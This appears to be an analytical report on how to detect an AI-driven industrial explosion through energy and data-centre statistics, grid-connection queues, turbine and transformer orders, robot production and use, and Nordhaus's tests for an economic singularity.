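The shift from fuels to electricity causes a larger error in the opposite direction. Suppose a food factory burns 100 units of gas and uses 20 units of electricity, then replaces its gas boilers with heat pumps that use 30 units of electricity. Its electricity use rises from 20 to 50 units and its total energy use falls from 120 to 50, while it makes the same amount of food. Similar shifts are under way in transport, heating and industry. Hindustan Times reports that the IEA expects electricity use to grow more than three times as fast as total energy use between 2025 and 2035. Looking at both series together reduces the risk of mistaking electrification for extra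 production.

Weather can outweigh all other influences on electricity demand within a single year. Indian electricity demand grew by only 1.6% in 2025, when an early monsoon reduced the need for cooling, and the IEA forecasts 7% growth for 2026. Peak load is even more sensitive to heat. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Outlook 2025*, a summary of the previous year's edition, projects that peak demand will rise by around 40% by 2035, largely because of cooling. A record peak in August may therefore reflect air conditioning more than factory activity.

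National figures also depend on where industry is located. A country that closes its aluminium smelters and imports the metal uses less electricity without using less aluminium. World totals avoid this problem, but they make a change that begins in one place harder to detect.

### A small part of a large whole

The IEA estimates that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, a rise of 17%. Consumption in those built for AI rose by 50%. Since world consumption reached 28,600 TWh in 2025 after growing by 3.0%, it must have been about 27,800 TWh in 2024. The extra 70 TWh therefore raised the world total by

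70 / 27,800 ≈ 0.25%,

or a quarter of a percentage point out of the three. The same answer comes from multiplying the data centres' share of consumption in 2024 by their growth rate (1.5% × 17%).

Data centres' contribution to growth in world electricity demand is small enough to be hard to see in the total. Down To Earth's *Global power demand to rise much faster over 2025-26 than past decade* (2025) reported that in July 2025 the IEA expected world demand to grow by 3.3% that year. The forecast was off by 0.3 percentage points, more than data centres' entire contribution. Growth had been 4.4% in 2024, when heatwaves raised demand. If data centre consumption kept growing by 17% a year and all other consumption by 2.8%, data centres would take about ten years to add a full percentage point to annual growth, and total growth would still be below 4%.

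The IEA's projections of data centre electricity demand in 2030 have changed little. In April 2025 the agency projected about 945 TWh, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). Spencer and Singh give 950 TWh, even though the largest technology companies had meanwhile announced a 75% increase in capital spending for 2026. The World Energy Outlook raised the figure to 1,000 TWh in November 2026, implying growth of about 16% a year from 2025. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that shortages of memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment moderate its outlook.

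Narrower figures show the build-out much more clearly. The IEA uses satellites to track 93 sites built specifically for AI. Their estimated capacity rose about tenfold to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026, doubling about every seven months. This rate overstates the growth of the whole industry, because a list of sites under construction or expansion leaves out older data centres that are not growing.

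Capacity also overstates what data centres draw from the grid. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) puts the world's data-centre capacity at 120 GW. Consumption of 485 TWh a year averages 55 GW, less than half that capacity. Operators install servers gradually and, according to Spencer and Singh, often request a larger grid connection than they need at first.

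Data-centre electricity also does not measure how much work AI does. Spencer and Singh report that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If AI data centres used 50% more electricity and each task took a tenth of the energy, they could do 15 times as many tasks. In practice, people have moved to uses such as video generation and long multi-step jobs, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer.

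### Connection queues and the Texas audit

Power stations and very large customers usually have to apply before they can connect to a grid, so applications reveal plans years ahead. More than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting to connect worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. This total mixes future supply with future demand because it includes power stations and batteries as well as data centres.

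A place in a grid-connection queue costs little compared with the project and can be very valuable, so a developer who wants one 500-megawatt data centre may apply in five places and build wherever it can connect first. The queues then contain 2,500 megawatts of requests for 500 megawatts of real demand.

By August 2026, large customers had asked the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, to connect an estimated 474 GW of demand (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is about five times the grid's record demand of a little over 90 GW. About 90% of the 1,800 or more projects were data centres. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of them, and ERCOT stopped approving new connections for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more.

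ERCOT had already planned to study the most advanced requests as a group. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the results of ERCOT's first sorting, in September.

| ERCOT's category | Projects | Power requested |
|---|---|---|
| Base load (top tier) | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Studied load (second tier) | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from the study | 373 | 302.2 GW |

The top tier makes up only 13% of the power in the table but would still add nearly three-quarters to the state's record peak, so it probably includes projects that nobody will build. ERCOT was only beginning to ask for proof such as permits and a lease or deed. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) gives a slightly lower total for the two accepted tiers and quotes an ERCOT official who expected the numbers to change as applicants disputed them. The chairman of the state's utility commission had said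 in June that much of the load would never arrive.

The Texas figures do not give a completion rate, because a project excluded from one study has not necessarily been cancelled. The best record of completion comes from American queues for new power stations. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that only about 14% of the capacity that joined these queues between 2000 and 2018 was operating by the end of 2023. The rate for data centres may be higher or lower, since they have richer backers than most wind farms but can also move to another state more easily.

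Policy also affects the queue. As of 28 November 2026 there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its pause, so a drop in new connections that autumn would not have meant that demand was weakening. The utility commission's staff have also proposed a standard contract under which large customers would pay the full cost of their connection facilities. If it came into force, many speculative applicants would probably withdraw, and the queue might shrink by half without any change in the pace of construction.

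### Power contracts and turbine orders

Signed contracts are better evidence than applications, because breaking them costs money. Technology companies signed around 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to Spencer and Singh. However, a contract can be signed years before a plant runs. Data-centre companies' agreements to buy power from small modular reactors, a new type of nuclear plant, grew from about 25 GW to 45 GW during 2025, but the first of those reactors will not run until around 2030. The date a contracted plant first delivers power is therefore a more useful indicator of physical change than the date the contract was signed.

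Orders for gas turbines are closer to production. Utility Dive counts 846 turbines ordered worldwide in 2025, more than double the 399 ordered in 2024. Their total capacity rose by only 72%, from 58.2 to 100.3 GW, because the average turbine was smaller. Buyers typically pay 10 to 15% of the price to reserve a place on the production line for about six months, and Siemens Energy, one of the main manufacturers, says that over 90% of its reservations become contracts. The contrast with Texas suggests that an indicator is much more reliable when it counts commitments backed by a deposit.

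Lead time, the wait between order and delivery, depends on the manufacturer's backlog and how fast it works through it. GE Vernova, another large manufacturer, expected a backlog of 80 GW at the end of 2025 and planned to make 24 GW a year by 2028, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*. At that higher rate, clearing the backlog would take more than three years, even with no new orders. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), an executive at a third manufacturer says that delivery times have reached five years. His company benefits if talk of shortages leads customers to order early, but the other figures are also consistent with long waits.

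Long lead times are good evidence of a build-out, but if anything they count against transformation, since an industry that could double its factories in a year would not keep customers waiting for five. But the wait is partly the manufacturers' choice. Semafor recounts how power companies rushed to buy turbines in the early 2000s, saturating the market and leaving manufacturers with cancelled orders and unused factory space. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply chain bottlenecks threaten US data centre power ambitions* found manufacturers still reluctant to expand because they doubted demand would last. Utility Dive argues that demand is broader this time, with orders from industry and from utilities replacing old plants. That would make a collapse less likely, but it also means AI does not explain the whole backlog.

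Transformers, which change the voltage between the power station and the customer, may be scarcer still. Siemens Energy is converting a turbine factory to make them, according to Wood Mackenzie. Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*, an Italian magazine article, puts the wait for large transformers at 24 to 48 months, up from 6 to 12, but gives no source. A published series of actual delivery dates, by transformer size, would be far more useful than the scattered estimates available now.

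### New generating capacity

Capacity additions count equipment that has been built, so abandoned plans do not inflate them. Fatih Birol, the IEA's head, said in November 2026 that the world had added about 5,000 GW of generating capacity in the past decade and would add around 12,000 GW in the next. *Electricity is becoming dominant energy source, says IEA chief* (2026) mistakenly presents this as growth in electricity generation. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) correctly notes that consumption need not rise in the same proportion.

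The difference is large because so much of the new capacity is solar. If a solar farm averages 15% of its maximum output, one gigawatt yields about 1.3 TWh a year, compared with about 7.9 TWh from a gigawatt of nuclear capacity running 90% of the time. Additions can be compared by converting them into the energy they are likely to produce each year. Data centre growth is modest by that measure too. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* projects that renewable output alone will grow by about 1,000 TWh a year, 14 times what data centres added to demand in 2025.

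Data centres that generate their own power also distort capacity figures, because they need spare generators to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. Spencer and Singh calculate that a site relying on its own gas plant must install 30 to 70% more capacity than it uses. They expect 15 to 27 GW of such plants to serve data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, whereas Tom's Hardware reports about 180 GW planned or under construction there. This gap is another reason to treat plans with caution, since satellite images analysed for the IEA report showed that only around a fifth of the American projects had begun clearing land or building.

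### Energy figures that would point to transformation

The most useful energy indicator is electricity use by industry outside the AI supply chain, which means excluding chip factories and the makers of servers, turbines and transformers as far as the data allow. The World Energy Outlook expects industrial electricity use to rise by about a quarter by 2035, or 2.3% a year. Binder's slower scenarios of full automation imply that utility output would grow by 15 to 19% a year. Growth between these rates is harder to interpret. China's total electricity consumption is growing by more than 5% a year, partly because of manufacturing, without anything like full automation, but the same rate in American industry would be remarkable.

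Two further conditions would rule out simpler explanations. Industry's total energy use should rise along with its electricity use, because otherwise factories may just be replacing gas with electricity. Generating capacity, measured by expected output, should grow too, because factories can draw more power from existing power plants for a while. If all three grew at 10% a year for several years in a rich country, electrification and hot summers could not explain the growth, though a war economy could.

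Construction speed is a more direct sign and could change earlier. Renewable power plants take between one and five years to complete, according to Tom's Hardware, and transmission work can take three to five times longer. Solar farms are already quick to build, so there is more room to speed up work on transmission lines, substations and nuclear plants. As with other buildings, permitting time needs to be measured separately.

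Electricity prices can help separate AI's effect on demand from its effect on supply. A build-out raises demand for electricity, which tends to push prices up. If AI made power plants cheaper and quicker to build, consumption could rise while prices fell. But prices also rise and fall for reasons other than AI. In the second quarter of 2026, wholesale prices in the European Union and Japan were more than 30% higher than a year earlier because a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz had cut gas supplies. Australian prices fell by about 45% over the same period, which the IEA attributes to renewables and batteries. The cost of building a plant is therefore a cleaner measure of AI's effect on supply than the price of electricity.

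### Growth that needs little energy

AI might also change production a great deal without using much more energy. Spencer and Singh estimate that faster economic growth due to AI would raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4% in 2035, because they expect most of that growth in knowledge-intensive services and rich countries, where extra output takes less energy. They also find that known uses of AI could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of final energy consumption, which could cancel most of the increase. Better factory scheduling, fewer rejected parts and shorter flight routes all raise output or cut costs while reducing energy use.

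This is a good reason not to treat flat energy use as proof that AI has changed nothing. It is a weaker objection to using energy as a test for an industrial explosion, because the IEA's estimate concerns an economy in which AI mostly helps with office work. Melting ore and moving heavy goods take energy however well the work is planned. If steel production quadrupled and the energy per tonne fell by 10%, steelmakers would still need 3.6 times as much energy. Even if AI halved the energy that industry needs per unit of output, which is far more than the savings in the IEA report, energy use would stay flat for only one doubling of output and would double with the next.

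## Robot production and use

Robot data help show whether people or machines do the work in a factory, which electricity use does not reveal. This matters because an industrial explosion would need machines that can take over manual jobs in mines, in factories and on building sites. Several organisations count the robots that companies make or sell each year. Growth depends on how much useful work those robots do rather than how many there are, but hardly anyone publishes data on that work.

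### Production of five kinds of robot

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates world production of five kinds of robot in 2025 and how quickly it had grown since 2022. The last column converts the study's doubling times to annual growth.

| Kind of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 300% |
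| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months | 130% |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 9% |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 29% |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 22% |

Adding these categories together would be misleading. The total would be about 50 million robots, two-thirds of them wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Robotic arms, which do nearly all the factory work, would make up about 1%.

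Denain and Rivière do not trust the humanoid trend, because doubling is much easier at a few hundred robots a year than at 500,000, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. They consider the quadruped trend more reliable, since companies use quadrupeds for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers, led by Unitree, have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and the cheapest models cost about $1,600. Such low prices attract buyers even if the robots become no more capable, so the growth in quadrupeds is only weak evidence of better AI.

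Denain and Rivière extend the trends to 2031 and project about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots a year. Their own doubling times imply only about 12 million quadrupeds, 73 million drones and 108 million wheeled robots. They may have used a different trend for the projection, but a gap this large shows that six-year extrapolations are unreliable.

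### Wartime production as a guide

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, buyers would want far more of them than factories could supply. To estimate how much production might speed up, Denain and Rivière look at earlier demand shocks, when demand for a product rose suddenly and sharply. For each shock, they compare the factors by which annual production grew before and after. Dividing the second by the first gives the acceleration.

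| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.24 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 |

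Denain and Rivière take a range of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases they consider most comparable. Synthetic rubber is far above this range, and FPV drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, are below it. Leaving out rubber is reasonable because the industry started from almost nothing and still took four years to build, but leaving out the drones is harder to justify, since they are the only robots in the table. However, a world total may understate the surge in drones, which took place mainly in the countries at war.

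With a doubling time of 10 months, quadruped production grows by a factor of 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3 a year. An acceleration of 1.4, the low end of the range, raises that factor to 3.2, and an acceleration of 2.2, the high end, raises it to 5.1. Production would then double in about 7 months at the low end (12 × ln 2 / ln 3.2) and 5 months at the high end. Denain and Rivière give 5 to 8 months. For arms, drones and wheeled robots, they give 10 to 16 months, while the same calculation gives 8 to 20.

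Multiplying annual factors in this way adds the same amount, between 0.34 and 0.79, to every product's continuous growth rate. Robotic arms would therefore go from 9% growth a year to between 52% and 140%. That is a much bigger change for their makers than for quadruped makers, who already more than double their output every year. Six cases are too few to show that slow-growing industries can speed up so much.

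Denain and Rivière also consider a scenario where the shock comes at the end of 2027. They assume that by then the world makes 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds a year, and that growth in humanoid production has slowed to doubling every nine months. Three years of accelerated growth would bring production to 10–30 million humanoids and 15–60 million quadrupeds a year. The ranges are wide because the difference between 1.4 and 2.2 compounds to a factor of nearly four over three years.

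It is unclear whether wartime production understates or overstates how fast robot production could grow. Robots that could replace much of the manual workforce might attract far more money than tanks did. But robot makers cannot order car factories to switch products, the way wartime governments could order them to make weapons.

### Factories and gearboxes

Historical growth rates do not show what would limit production, so Denain and Rivière also estimate how fast companies could build factories and obtain parts. With unlimited money, they expect building a new robot factory to take six to nine months in China, where 10 to 12 months is more usual, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. Ford, for example, converted its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

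One estimate of the floor space needed to make humanoid robots is based on a factory of the American company Agility Robotics. The factory covers 6,500 square metres and makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, with a target of 10,000. If it reached 60% of that target, it would make about one robot per square metre a year, roughly the same output per square metre as a car plant. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would need about ten square kilometres of factory, or twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

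Denain and Rivière think 40,000 to 120,000 people could run those plants. That estimate is probably too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people in its factory, and at that ratio ten million humanoids would take nearly 800,000 workers. Larger factories should need fewer people per robot, as Denain and Rivière point out, but economies of scale would have to cut that number by at least 85% to bring it within their range. None of these figures includes the people who make the parts.

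Most humanoid parts are plentiful. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, small gearboxes that turn the fast, weak rotation of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid has one at each major joint, 20 to 40 in all. Planetary reducers carry heavy loads in the thighs. Factories make about three million of them a year, and the typical humanoid in the study uses six. Even if all of them went into humanoids, they would be enough for only 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, set the same limit, since the world makes about two million a year and each humanoid uses four. The next scarcest parts, torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, would allow 1.25 million humanoids a year.

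Reducers are easier to make than chips because they need no clean rooms and their tolerances are a thousand times looser. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 without a shock and think it could grow 10 to 30 times with one. They combine this with the time needed for factories to estimate the following annual production rates for the end of 2030, assuming the shock comes at the end of 2027.

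| Kind of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | about 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The middle figures for humanoids and quadrupeds are harder to reach together than separately, because both kinds of robot use the same planetary reducers. A quadruped takes about four. Five million humanoids and eight million quadrupeds would need 62 million reducers, 21 times current output, and the upper ends of the two ranges would need 40 times. That exceeds the growth Denain and Rivière consider plausible, even before counting the machines that already use these reducers.

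More dexterous hands would tighten the limit further. Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators per hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that hands like these could triple the number of reducers in each robot. However, simple grippers may be enough for warehouses and light manufacturing, and better software has often made up for crude hardware. Existing output of a part is also a weak indicator if robot makers want a new design. Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026), a Bulgarian news article, quotes Elon Musk as saying that almost all the components of Optimus are new and have no established supply chain.

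The study is useful as a baseline because it mostly sets aside robots that build robots and assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion. Production would have to double about every seven months to grow from 16,000 humanoids in 2025 to between five and ten million in 2030. Even that pace would not show that an industrial explosion had begun, because by these estimates people could achieve it with enough money and urgent demand. A better sign would be a fall in the hours of human work per robot, including hours worked at gearbox and motor suppliers.

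### Five million industrial robots

Industrial robots have a much longer statistical record than humanoids. Factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026) puts the figure at 603,000. The federation, a trade body, counts only machines that move along at least three axes and that a user can reprogram for different jobs, which excludes a machine that can only fill bottles, even if it runs without human help.

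China installed 354,000 robots, 20% more than in 2024 and 59% of the world total. The rest of the world installed about 249,000, barely more than the year before. Installations rose by 12% in the United States but fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany, where car makers bought fewer. If AI had made robots much more useful to factories in general, demand would probably have risen in all of these countries. The federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, a pace at which annual installations would double in almost ten years.

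The trend here also depends on the years chosen. Regional figures in the International Federation of Robotics' *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) add up to about 545,000 installations in 2022. Growth from that level to 603,000 in 2025 averages 3.4% a year. At that rate, installations would double in about 20 years, compared with the eight years that Denain and Rivière estimate for arms. At the growth rate for 2025 alone, they would double in less than seven years.

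The figure of five million robots in use is an estimate. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots*, explains that the federation assumes every robot works for 12 years and then leaves service at once, except in Japan, where the robot association supplies its own figure. The stock at the end of 2025 is therefore roughly the sum of installations from 2014 to 2025, and adding up the regional figures and the latest year gives about 5.06 million.

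The evidence for an average robot life of 12 years is thin. A pilot study with large robot makers in 2000 suggested that the average might be closer to 15 years, while Müller expects cheap recent models to last less than five. If robots lasted eight years on average, the same installations would give a stock of about 3.9 million, or 2.7 million if they lasted five. The stock's growth rate would change less, to about 6% with an eight-year life and 9% with a five-year life.

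The 12-year rule also means that the stock figure does not reflect when factories retire their robots. If a plant closes and scraps its three-year-old robots, they stay in the statistics for another nine years. The 213,000 or so robots installed in 2014 will drop out of the figure for 2026 even if most of them still work. If installations reach the 655,000 that the federation forecasts for that year, the reported stock will grow by about 9% regardless of how many old robots owners retire. The rule would matter much less in an industrial explosion, because if installations doubled every year, robots more than five years old would make up only about 3% of the total.

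Some of the installations counted are shipments, because many suppliers know only when a robot left their warehouse. The robot may then spend months with the company that fits it into a production line, or a reseller may send it to another country. The federation also counts an arm mounted on a mobile platform as two robots, the arm as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot.

Robot density is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, which allows comparison between countries of different sizes. For 2025, the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) gives a world average of 152, or one robot for every 66 workers. South Korea has 1,066, Germany 469, the United States 323 and China 193.

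Changes in density are hard to interpret because the employment data are often preliminary. The previous year's world average was 132, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe Asia and Americas*. Density therefore rose by 15% while the number of robots rose by 9%, so the rest of the increase must come from a smaller employment figure. South Korea's density appears to have fallen by 13% from the 1,220 that the federation gave for 2024, although the country installed another 30,000 robots. A revised count of workers is a more likely explanation than the removal of thousands of robots. Density also rises when a factory dismisses workers for lack of orders, so a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean more automation.

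### Why humanoid counts disagree

The lowest total for 2025 is about 7,000 humanoids, from the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). This total covers robots taller than 140 centimetres that suppliers sold for commercial and professional uses other than research and entertainment. Under the federation's supplier questionnaire, *Humanoid Robot Survey*, a robot must have a human-like torso, arms and senses and operate without remote control, but it can have wheels instead of legs. The height limit alone excludes many robots, such as Unitree's G1, which is about 130 centimetres tall.

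Even this narrow count probably includes robots that do no productive work. In Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, says that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions and to companies that use them to generate data for training AI models. The federation also acknowledges that humanoids at work often need a person to control them remotely. Its questionnaire excludes remote control, so suppliers may have interpreted the definition generously.

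Broader counts are roughly twice as high. Denain and Rivière estimate that 16,000 humanoids of all sizes and purposes were produced. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) cites a report that put Chinese shipments in 2025 at about 14,400, or 84.7% of the world total, which implies about 17,000 worldwide. Other estimates for 2025 range from about 13,000 to 18,600.

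The gap between these totals depends much more on which robots are included than on when companies count them. Unitree's listing prospectus shows that the company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sales. Booked sales were lower than shipments because some customers had not yet accepted their robots by the end of the year. The largest of these figures exceeds the smallest by about 10%, whereas the federation's total is less than half of Denain and Rivière's.

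Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ about as much. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives 19,100 shipments worldwide, and Yu's *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (2026) gives over 22,000. Liao reports that a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone.

The industry body and TechNode disagree about the number of robots, but both put China's share of the world total at about 97%. In TechNode's figures, AGIBOT shipped 8,400 robots and Unitree 5,900, which leaves about 4,200 for all other Chinese makers. If those two figures are right, the others would have to have shipped more than 25,000 to reach the industry body's total. The industry body may have included small educational or entertainment robots that the other counts leave out, but it did not disclose its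 method.

Mixing these counts can greatly distort the growth rate. TechNode's figures rose from 5,100 in the first half of 2025 to 19,100 a year later, a doubling time of about six months, which agrees with Denain and Rivière. Liao warns against comparing the 14,400 robots that China shipped in all of 2025 with the 40,000 it reportedly shipped in the next six months, which would give a doubling time of less than four months.

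Forecasts of humanoid robot shipments also differ. For 2026, TechNode reports a projection of 60,000 shipments worldwide, while Reuters cites a Bank of America estimate of 90,000. For 2030, the bank expects 1.2 million, while TechNode's projection is 500,000. Chloe Liao (2026) reports in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* that Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China alone from 28,000 to 50,000. By June, China had shipped four-fifths of that number according to the industry body's count, but less than two-fifths according to TechNode's. Such a forecast can't be checked unless the forecaster specifies which count to use.

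### Measuring useful work

Suppose that a country has 40,000 humanoids, of which 10% do paid work for 1,000 hours a year at half the speed of a person. Together they do

40,000 × 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 2 million

hours' worth of human work, about as much as 1,000 full-time employees. The other 36,000 may dance at trade fairs or collect data in laboratories. If half of the robots had paid work instead of a tenth, the amount of work would increase fivefold without a single new shipment. In Trammell's formula for the growth of a robot population, a robot on display adds to the stock *K* but lowers *A*, the number of new robots that the average robot can build in a year.

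These sales still have some value as an early sign, because data collection may make later robots more capable. But they depend on the budgets of AI developers, which could shrink before the robots become useful to anyone else.

Hours of paid work are the most direct measure of robot use. They should include only the time a robot spends on a task that a customer would otherwise pay a person or another machine to do. Rental contracts could supply the data, since a customer who pays by the hour has a reason to check the hours. The International Federation of Robotics notes that renting is already the most common way to obtain professional service robots in the United States.

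A robot can work many hours and save little labour if people keep having to help it. If it works at a fraction *p* of human speed and needs *n* interventions an hour that take *m* minutes each, every hour of robot work saves

*p* − *nm* / 60

hours of human work. At half of human speed, with six interventions of four minutes, that is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 hours. Halving the number of interventions would raise the saving to 0.3 hours. The robot would save three times as much labour although it worked no faster, and production figures would not register the improvement at all. The count of interventions has to include remote operators as well as people on the factory floor, because a worker who steers a robot from another city is still doing the work.

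Time between failures matters most on production lines. A robot that runs for an average of 20 hours before breaking down and takes two hours to repair is available 91% of the time. If ten such robots work one after another with no stock of parts between them, and any failure stops the line, the line runs only 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.39). A robot that performs well alone may therefore be of little use in a factory until it becomes much more reliable.

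Cost per task combines most of these measures with the price of the robot. Suppose a robot costs $38,000 a year, including purchase, repairs and supervision, and completes 100 tasks an hour. If it works 4,000 hours a year, each task costs 9.5 cents. If it works only 1,000 hours and its annual cost stays the same, each task costs 38 cents. A worker who earns $40,000 a year and completes 200 tasks an hour for 2,000 hours costs 10 cents a task. The robot is therefore slightly cheaper than the worker in the first case and almost four times as expensive in the second. Payback estimates such as Davidson and Hadshar's assume long working hours, which few humanoids have yet achieved.

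Repeat orders are a simpler test that doesn't require access to a company's accounts. A customer may place a first order as an experiment or for publicity, but one that has used ten robots for a year and buys a hundred more for the same job has probably found them worth the price. Orders should not count if they come from the robot maker's own investors or subsidiaries, or if a subsidy covers most of the price.

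### What factory trials have disclosed

Companies have published little of this information. Bieller told Reuters that car makers, among the most important early customers, were testing humanoids in "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers". According to TechNode, more than 70% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to industrial and commercial uses, while a year earlier the share was about half. Both statements can be true if many of the commercial robots work as showroom guides or greeters.

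UBTECH, another Chinese maker, has had teams of its Walker S robots handle, sort, assemble and inspect parts on trial production lines. It recorded 1,079 sales in its full-size humanoid category in 2025, as Liao reports, and by December could make more than 6,000 a year. Capacity is a poor proxy for sales, and neither figure shows how long the robots worked or how often people had to intervene.

The most specific figures come from AGIBOT (2026), which announced its 10,000th humanoid in March. At the car-parts supplier Joyson Electronics, its G2 robot completes an assembly step in as little as 12.97 seconds and succeeds more than 99% of the time. At that speed, it would attempt about 278 steps an hour, so a 99% success rate would mean a failure about every 22 minutes, and a 99.9% rate would mean one every 3.6 hours. Whether either rate is good enough depends on whether the robot can recover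 from a failure by itself. AGIBOT does not disclose that, nor the length of the trial, the number of interventions or the cost.

At Longcheer Technology, G2 robots load and unload tablet computers at testing stations. AGIBOT reports that this work has moved from validation to scaled production, and that the partners plan to add hundreds of robots. If Longcheer pays for them and keeps using them, the repeat order would show that the robots are useful. The thousand or more workstations at Joyson that AGIBOT mentions are weaker evidence because they are only places where a humanoid might fit.

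AGIBOT took about a year to go from 1,000 robots to 5,000 and another three months to reach 10,000, a fivefold rise in the production rate to 20,000 a year. If TechNode's figure of 8,400 shipments in six months is right, the rate had not increased further by the summer, since that amounts to 16,800 a year. The company's milestones are cumulative totals and do not show how many of the robots are still running.

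UBTECH has also opened a factory in which humanoids assemble other humanoids, according to a headline summary in Rzeczpospolita. An industrial explosion would require robots to build robots, but a single assembly step is a small part of making one, and robotic arms have helped to build other robots for years. To judge such a factory's progress, an outsider would need to know how many hours of human labor go into each finished robot, at the plant and at its suppliers, and how that number changes from year to year.

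## Testing for a break from trend and for AI as its cause

A rise in factory output, electricity use or robot numbers may be chance, the continuation of an old trend, or a real change unrelated to AI. Telling these apart takes a statistical test for a break from trend, then separate evidence about its cause. The economist William Nordhaus devised the best-known set of tests.

### Nordhaus's six tests

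*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021) examined whether the American economy was nearing a point after which progress in computing and AI would make growth rise rapidly. A draft with the same title (Nordhaus 2017) explains the reasoning and results in detail, using data that end between 2012 and 2015.

His argument depends on how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace labour. In his model, output grows at the rate

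*g* = *a*(*h* + *k*) + (1 − *a*)*n*

where *a* is capital's share of income, *h* is how fast capital improves, *k* is how fast the amount of capital grows, and *n* is how fast the workforce grows. With a constant workforce, *h* = 10% and *k* = 5%, output grows by 6% a year if capital's share is 40% and by 13.5% if it is 90%. Higher output also pays for more investment, which raises *k*, so growth keeps accelerating.

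Capital's share rises in this way only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. If it is below 1, the share shrinks and economic growth falls back to the growth rate of the workforce. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth accelerates sharply after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year, Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity, when capital's share passes 80%. Wages also rise rapidly, even as labour's share of income approaches zero, so rapid wage growth would not be evidence against the hypothesis.

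| Test | Reasoning | Result in the 2017 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Capital must be able to replace labour easily | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Rising productivity growth | Output accelerates faster than the workforce | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Rising capital share | Income shifts from workers to machines | Positive: up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
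| Accelerating ratio of capital to output | Improving machines accumulate faster than output grows | Negative: a slow fall since 1960 |
| Rising information share of capital | The fastest-improving capital takes over | Positive, but slow |
| Productivity growth missing from official accounts | Poor measurement could hide an acceleration | Negative: no broad acceleration outside information technology |

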